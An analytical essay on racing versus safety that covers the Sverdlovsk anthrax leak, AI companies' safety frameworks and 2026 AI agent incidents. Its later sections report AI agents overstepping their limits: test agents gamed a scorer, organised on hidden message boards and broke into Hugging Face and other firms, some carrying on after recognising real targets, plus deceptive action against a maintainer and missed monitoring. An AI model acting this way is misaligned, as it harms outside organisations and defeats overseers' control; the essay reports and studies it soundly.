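Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, lies 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow and had 1.2 million people in 1979. A military base there, Compound 19, produced anthrax for weapons. Anthrax bacteria survive outside the body as tough spores. Most infections come through cuts in the skin, but people who breathe in the spores are much more likely to die.

The usual explanation of the leak is a missing filter. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Alibek heard that one shift had removed a clogged filter and left a note asking the next shift to replace it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that nobody replaced the filter, and the machines ran for several hours while spores escaped through the exhaust vent.

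This story is plausible but second-hand, and its date is probably wrong. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* notes that Alibek dates the accident to 30 March, while most sources put it in early April. If the rest is true, the immediate cause was a failure to pass on a message at what Alibek calls his directorate's busiest production plant. The rivalry with the United States helps explain why the army was making anthrax in a large city, but there is no good evidence that it made the workers forget the filter.

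Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Soviet journals reported in 1980 that people had fallen ill after eating it or touching sick animals. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and sheep were dying of it south of the city. American agencies said that the victims had inhaled spores from the base. Some scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, doubted the American account. According to the National Security Archive, others pointed out that even if there had been a leak, it might have come from defensive research, which the convention allowed.

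In 1988, two Soviet physicians presented the meat story in the United States. Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence. They got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, said that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the leak. He gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee then expressed doubt that the base was responsible.

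### How Meselson and colleagues found the source

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) settled the question in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* by working out where the victims had been. Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, the researchers used a government list of 68 dead people whose families were due compensation, together with gravestones, pathologists' notes and hospital lists. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead.

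Investigators knew where 66 patients, including some survivors, lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat is unlikely to have caused cases in a straight line.

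Five army reservists helped to date the leak. They lived and worked outside the strip, but had attended daytime classes at the base next to Compound 19, starting on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport show that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, for most of that day. It seldom blew that way again that month. If the reservists breathed in the spores at their classes, a single leak on 30 March could not have infected them.

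One objection was that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the base than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud of spores widens as it drifts, so it reaches more people even as it weakens. In their model, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and 3 kilometres from the source, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of 4. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped.

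The map is strong evidence of where the spores came from, but it could not show what the base had been doing with them or why they escaped. Meselson and colleagues left both questions open.

They counted 66 deaths, after adding one unidentified man to the 68 people on the compensation list and removing three whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax. The Soviet account had given 64. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* also cites witnesses who spoke of about 105 deaths and an article that put the number as high as a thousand.

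A toll near a thousand is hard to believe, because the compensation list includes 41 of the 42 anthrax deaths that pathologists had identified and 46 of the 48 deaths on the hospital lists. If it had missed hundreds of victims, many of them should have appeared in those other records. The biggest gap in this evidence is Compound 19 itself, where about 5,000 people lived and the researchers did no interviews.

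### What secrecy cost

The city's doctors identified anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the leak. According to the dates in Meselson and colleagues' list of cases, at least 41 of the 66 victims died after that day. Antibiotics can cure the disease if treatment starts early enough. Health teams gave them to patients' households, but warned the public about meat. If they had known about the cloud, they could have treated everybody in its path, starting at the ceramics factory where 18 of the known patients worked. It isn't clear how soon the commanders at Compound 19 realised what had happened, so nobody can say how many lives a prompt warning would have saved.

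Secrecy also kept other laboratories from learning from the mistake. The army closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, much as the government had moved the plague institute in 1937. The move protected Sverdlovsk but did not end the programme. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes documents in which Soviet leaders were still debating how to maintain the cover-up in the last years of the Cold War, after a top scientist had defected to Britain and begun to reveal the programme. Danzig advises helping opponents keep control of their own systems, which is hard to do when an opponent denies that those systems exist.

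### Whether the United States was worse off

This case gives some support to defenders of racing. After the United States stopped its biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union sped up its own, even while signing a treaty that banned such work. American intelligence about the Soviet programme in the 1970s was meagre and often unreliable. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Soviet plans for all-out war called for plagues to kill Americans who had survived the nuclear bombs. Zilinskas adds that no NATO country was well prepared for such an attack. The Soviet Union never carried out the attack, but the strains probably still exist in Russian military freezers.

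If the United States had kept its own biological weapons, they would not have protected any American from Soviet plague, and they would probably not have deterred an attack meant to follow a nuclear war. Vaccines, medicines and better intelligence would have helped more, and the Biological Weapons Convention allowed all of these.

A continued American programme might also have made the Soviet one grow faster. Zilinskas thinks the Soviet Union may have expanded its programme after the Second World War partly because it discovered the American, British and Canadian ones. He also suggests that Nixon's decision may have helped the Soviet officials who considered germs useless as weapons, although they lost the argument. By stopping, the United States also avoided the risk of a leak like the one at Sverdlovsk. It was probably better off on the whole, although the Soviet threat grew.

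The United States was still exposed to Soviet accidents. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, so the leak remained a local disaster, but smallpox or a drug-resistant plague might have spread abroad. Soviet weapons scientists seem to have understood this. Zilinskas reports that they saw China as a likely target, and reasons that contagious germs would have been a bad choice there because no ocean lay between the two countries to contain them. In terms of the break-even test, the United States had reduced the risk from its own work but had little influence on the risk from Soviet work.

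The United States could stop its biological weapons programme without giving up much, because it had nuclear weapons and thought that germs added little to them. Racing would hardly have improved its position, so even a small risk of accident made stopping worthwhile. A government that expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would give up far more by stopping, so it can take little reassurance from the American experience with germs.

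## AI developers' safety commitments under competition

Private companies build the most advanced AI systems, so the claim that a race makes each side sacrifice caution for speed is partly a claim about how companies behave. Many of them have published rules for handling dangerous systems. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed. The rules are voluntary, and each company writes its own. Three leading developers have included statements about how a rival's conduct would affect their own precautions, which are unusually direct evidence about competition.

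The rules are broadly similar. A company tests a new AI model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before developing it further.

### How a rival's conduct counts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

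The framework also has a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger everyone already faces and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. To use the clause, OpenAI must first confirm the release, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

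Two companies that both follow this clause can't push each other to weaken their safeguards, because each must keep its own stronger than the other's. A third developer that ignores safety could still lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. Its internal Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a careless rival can affect ordinary release decisions too.

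Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety of advanced AI a "global public good" and warns that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. When DeepMind decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers safeguard them. It reasons that if equally capable models are already available with few safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk.

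This reasoning applies much better to misuse than to accidents. A criminal who already has one unguarded model gains little from a second, but a rival's unsafe system does not make a developer's own system any less likely to cause an accident. If each of two systems has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%. DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. Its list of considerations for releasing models that can automate AI research, or that may pursue goals of their own, does not include rivals' models, although DeepMind does compare itself with rivals when deciding how well to protect such models from theft. OpenAI's clause does not separate the two risks and applies even to AI that improves AI, where the concern in OpenAI's framework is that people might lose control.

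### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if Anthropic could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, but kept the safeguards it already had.

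Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an executive as saying, more bluntly, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

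The old pledge was weaker than it looked because it already depended on what Anthropic's rivals did. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the first version that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 made the dependence on rivals much more prominent.

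The new policy makes three commitments that depend on competitors. The last row of the table shows a case that none of them covers.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
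| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own precautions at least match theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless or secretive | No commitment to delay |

A company that delays only while it has a clear lead behaves much like the leading team in the open version of the 2013 model. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is a form of conditional cooperation, but it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor is careful. If there are four competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the condition is met only 41% of the time. Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless competitor,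 which is the most dangerous case in most of the formal models.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even in cases the table's commitments don't cover. Both statements leave the decision entirely to Anthropic.

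### Can a careful company do harm by pausing?

Anthropic's argument resembles that of the runner in Grace's thin-ice example who thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob. The expected-value formula from the break-even test shows when this argument holds. If enmity is zero, only the chance of avoiding disaster counts. In an invented example, the company has a 40% chance of finishing first and a 10% risk of disaster if it does. Pausing would cut these to 10% and 5%, and a rival's victory carries a 20% risk. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 84% if the company carries on and 81.5% if it pauses, so carrying on is safer even though it doubles the risk from the company's own system.

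Modest changes in the assumed risks reverse this result. If the rivals' risk is below about 12%, pausing is safer. If carrying on makes the rivals hurry and raises their risk from 20% to 25%, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 81%, slightly lower than if the company pauses. To justify carrying on, the company has to be right that its rivals are more dangerous than it is and that its own haste does not make them much more dangerous. It is poorly placed to judge either point, because it sees little of its rivals' internal work and has a commercial interest in the answer.

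Competition was only one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) explains that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It adds that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a security standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop the most capable attackers and that RAND considers "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would still have faced ambiguous tests and a standard it could not meet.

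The timing of Anthropic's policy change is a little awkward. The old policy required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own if that model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. However, Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its later and more capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

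Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without giving anything in return. A pause would also have been a more credible warning than a report that admits the danger while defending the release. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would break.

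Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If it defends a decision mainly by arguing that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, it must describe how it compares with those rivals, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use that argument unnoticed. Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress, because the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

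### Time for testing

The evidence that companies spend less time on testing is weaker than the evidence that they have qualified their promises. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. In its framework that April, OpenAI said it could now improve and release models more often, so it needed tests that could keep up. It planned to rely on automated tests, with periodic in-depth studies to check them.

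A shorter review may be just as good if the company has automated slow work. But OpenAI describes its automated tests as measuring "proxies" for dangerous abilities, and a quick test of a proxy can miss what a longer study would find. OpenAI attributes the faster releases to advances in AI reasoning, which need less training, and does not mention competition. Those advances make frequent releases possible, but a company without rivals could have used the same methods and released less often.

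In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. It found that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also admitted that some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do, though it thought this posed little risk.

Biology gives a clearer example of speed undermining care. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests can no longer establish whether the biological risk is low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The trial would be more useful if AI advanced more slowly, whatever the reason for its current pace.

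Competition can also make companies more careful. Anthropic hoped that its first policy would start a "race to the top", and it notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The latest adds thresholds that take effect at lower levels of capability and raises the security required for models that people could misuse. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, these changes improve the framework, but it still relies on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

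### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the company needs. That is a real burden, but a modest one in a fast-growing industry. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes, about seven weeks of growth makes up for the extra 20%.

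On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that it needed stronger safeguards, and the news agency AFP reported two days later that the company had begun releasing the model. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before reaching this level, but it was still revising the framework when it already had a model close to the threshold.

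A broader pause followed in September. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, Reuters reported, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI said it was pacing its work, had paused internal training and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

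Anthropic had also slowed some of its work. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Both companies lost time in a close contest by pausing, and OpenAI also gave up a product launch. A simple version of the racing argument, in which rivals never stop, cannot explain these decisions. But OpenAI acted after its own systems had caused trouble, when it had selfish reasons to be careful. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a company whose agents break into other firms' computers risks lawsuits and regulation. The models predict that companies will take too little care over the danger to others, and a company can neglect that danger while still pausing to fix a faulty product. The pauses are therefore better evidence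 that companies become careful after an accident than that they will hold back before one.

### Calls for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slower pace in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match that commitment. Employees have also called for pacing in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

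The two companies thus unilaterally accepted the part of Amodei's plan that slows them little, and left the rest to joint action. This is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested earlier that no single company could slow down without regulators. Outside evaluators might still help with pacing later because, as Fudenberg and Koh argue, they make it harder to break an agreement in secret.

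### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan doubts that it will slow them.

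The accord's audits could still make some existing promises easier to trigger. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that every competitor near the most dangerous capabilities is careful, but until now it has had no regular source of such evidence. An outside auditor at each company might provide it if the auditors examine the right risks and share enough of what they find. The accord could then slow Anthropic a little through Anthropic's own policy. But a developer outside the accord could prevent this if it came close to the same capabilities and could not show that it was careful.

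### Commercial rivals and China

The clauses about competitors apply equally to American and Chinese companies, and none mentions China. OpenAI refers to "another frontier AI developer", Anthropic to "competitors", and Google DeepMind to "other publicly available models". The objection to slowing down that Gan attributes to Amodei and others is also about losing commercial leadership to a rival.

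Anthropic's policy mentions foreign states mainly as possible thieves of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable systems protect their weights against the strongest attackers who are not part of a credible safety agreement. Developers within such an agreement would not need to guard their weights against each other, so an agreement that included Chinese developers could lower security costs for both sides. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a "race to the bottom", which is the closest the policy comes to discussing a race between states.

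These documents are therefore good evidence that commercial rivalry weakens promises about future safety measures, but only weak evidence of how rivalry with China affects AI companies. Rivalry with China may affect them less directly, through regulation. In explaining its new policy, Anthropic complains that governments have moved slowly on AI safety and that the political climate has shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth". It doesn't say whom America is meant to compete with. If fear of China accounts for much of that shift, the rivalry makes companies less careful by discouraging governments from setting common rules that would let companies slow down together.

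## The AI agent accidents of 2026

The argument against racing assumes that the main danger of advanced AI is accident. AI agents are models that use software tools and carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had disclosed cases of their own. Nobody intended any of these attacks, and the developers' accounts are unusually detailed, so they show clearly how accidents with advanced systems happen.

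### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to see the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards in its commercial products and let some of them work for days. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no internet access.

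Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no route to the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40%, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

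Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that an internal service for installing software also let them leave notes for each other, and about 1,200 of them used it as a message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and followed coordinators. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet, and about 700 agents later joined the attack.

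The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied passwords and some private data. They also misused customers' accounts at two other services, and by 19 July they had taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were looking for test solutions, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of the first messages, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags, and the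 attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Even so, the agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because the attack was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 already established on the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

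### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to break out to the internet because its task needed files it could not reach. Four days later, another left the first note asking other agents for help.
- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
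- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were misusing the software service. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the service, staff discovered that an intruder had administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, which also erased the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

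The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked that activity to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI therefore took about nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible, and its staff had first seen the underlying behaviour some eight weeks before they understood it.

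OpenAI blames both human mistakes and faults in the models. The people who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was, because the team that saw it in May had not warned enough people. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI revised its monitoring after studying this incident.

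The faults in the models came partly from training. OpenAI had trained the main model, a research prototype it never meant to release, to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Training also rewarded the model for cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI found that such behaviour, a small-scale example of the alignment problem, became more common as training went on.

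OpenAI had written about this kind of cheating a decade earlier, so it could have predicted that some agents would look for a way around impossible tasks. It had less reason to expect hundreds of them to organise. Both are accident risks, but they need different remedies. Better alarms and a quicker response would have stopped the attack, but they would not have made the models less inclined to cheat.

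METR's investigation confirms much of what the agents did but little of what OpenAI's staff did. The safeguards, the training and OpenAI's response were outside its scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records to read, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the agents ran on. They warn that its account may be too charitable. The description of the human errors relies on OpenAI's own statements, although a company has little reason to invent warnings that it missed.

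### Three breaches by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest case dated from April.

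In each test, Claude had to find a flag hidden in a fictional network. It was told in the instructions that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the internet connection open, so Claude could get online without breaking out of the environment.

Of the three models involved, only a research prototype stopped when it worked out that it was attacking a real company. By then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into the company's application. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, taking passwords and gaining access to several hundred rows of data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site,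 where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used passwords stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information and were doing what the test asked. That explanation is fair for the early part of each run, but it explains less about Opus 4.7, which kept going after it no longer held the false belief. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

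Detection was slow here too. Anthropic found the breaches on 24 July, a day after starting to look, and tried to notify the organisations three days later. The two it could reach had not noticed the breaches.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute, a government body that assesses advanced models, deliberately gave agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. It ran one exercise 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took the other two.

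In one sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code past the maintainer of a real piece of software, who rejected it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of harm. It noticed the activity on 28 July and, according to Cyber Daily, opened an investigation within an hour. It published its account a week later.

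The internet access in AISI's runs was intentional, which makes it harder to blame Mythos 5's earlier conduct on a faulty connection. The runs began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what its agents had done. AISI counted failed attempts in a test with open internet access, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a wide range of tests, so AISI's 8% is not comparable with Anthropic's one in 23,500.

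| Case | Human error | Unpredicted behaviour | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Missed warnings, impossible tasks, no monitors on the tests | Agents organised themselves and attacked an outside company | Private code, passwords and some data taken; customer accounts at two other services misused; OpenAI's own systems compromised |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | Internet left open by mistake, no live monitoring | Continued after recognising a real target | Passwords taken, company database entered |
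| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | The same | Explained away signs that the internet was real | Malicious software ran on 15 computers, one security company breached |
| Anthropic's research prototype | The same | Searched widely for other targets, then stopped itself | One company's application breached |
| AISI's runs | Open internet and weaker filters, by choice | Sustained action against real people | None known |

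### Why safety tests were the setting

All the break-ins in the table began in safety tests that developers or governments run. Developers have to find out what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs, and they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. So testers give the newest models the fewest restrictions and have them hack in realistic environments, where a real target is easy to mistake for a fictional one.

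The same models are probably safer in ordinary use. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and controls that surround its commercial products, preliminary results showed that the tendency to attack other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. But problems also arose outside safety tests. The first message board appeared in May among agents in training, which were working on tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet.

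In the 2013 model, safety is a single quantity that a team can trade for speed. The accidents show at least two kinds of care, testing models and containing the tests, which can conflict. A developer that tested less would have had fewer accidents like these, but would have known less about its models when it released them. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked care in containing the tests. The Hugging Face case also counts against Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a system is harmless until its release, since the model that led the attack was never going to be released.

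### Why the number of known accidents is a poor guide

Three disclosures came close together, between 21 July and 4 August, partly because people were looking for accidents. Anthropic's first breach happened in April but became public in July, after OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. Without that search, no breaches at Anthropic would have been counted, and the companies affected would not have known about them. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry.

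The published cases appear to be only a small part of the total. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, though it does not suggest that these were all as serious. Companies are also running far more tests than before. Anthropic's first cybersecurity evaluation, in February 2025, consisted of 40 exercises. When the number of runs, the models' ability and the effort spent searching for incidents all rise together, nobody can tell from the number of disclosures whether a typical run has become more dangerous.

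This makes comparisons between developers unreliable. A company that reviews its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. The three disclosures all involve American models, and they are not evidence that Chinese developers have more accidents or fewer.

### Whether haste was a cause

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names haste or competition as a cause of its accidents. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its partner and too little checking. OpenAI blames the models' behaviour, gaps in its safeguards and a poor response to early warnings. METR did not examine whether haste or competition was a cause.

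Some details in OpenAI's account suggest hurry. It resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after discovering that an intruder had taken administrator control of an internal service, and before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. On 27 June its staff let a test continue despite misbehaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A company with no rivals might have waited longer, but staff who had never seen agents organise an attack might have made the same decisions without time pressure. Nobody at OpenAI has admitted to putting a deadline first, as the Osprey's programme manager did, but a company facing questions about liability has good reason not to. OpenAI says that it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

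AISI's case is some evidence against racing as the explanation for the accidents. The institute has no product to sell and is not trying to build the most capable AI, yet its test also led to attacks on real people. Shepparton News links lax safeguards in testing to the companies' eagerness to sell agents to businesses, but this is a journalist's inference, and it fits the companies better than it fits AISI.

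The accidents give firmer support to another premise of the argument, that care takes time. OpenAI reports that it moved staff from other projects to security work after the attack, at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company in a close race would want to avoid both.

### Accidents compared with deliberate misuse

Deliberate misuse of AI has also led to break-ins. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The accidental breaches of 2026 also affected only a handful of organisations, so the number of victims does not show which danger is larger.

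Deliberate and accidental break-ins probably differ more in how much harm each one does. A spy chooses targets for their value and keeps what he steals. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better test score and had no other use for Hugging Face's passwords. With the same access, a person who meant harm could have done much more damage. Spies and criminals also try again when a defence stops them, whereas a developer that has had an accident wants to prevent the next one. OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents on purpose, in attacks more sophisticated than the one its own agents carried out. On the evidence of 2025 and 2026, misuse of existing systems is at least as great a danger as accidents.

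The first premise of the argument against racing, that accidents are the greater danger, is therefore mostly a claim about future systems. It would become true if a far more capable system did something its builders could not stop. Nothing that serious happened in July. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its systems within days, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own or trying to copy itself elsewhere. As with Castle Bravo, the accidents mainly hurt outsiders, but this time the harm was small enough for them to recover.

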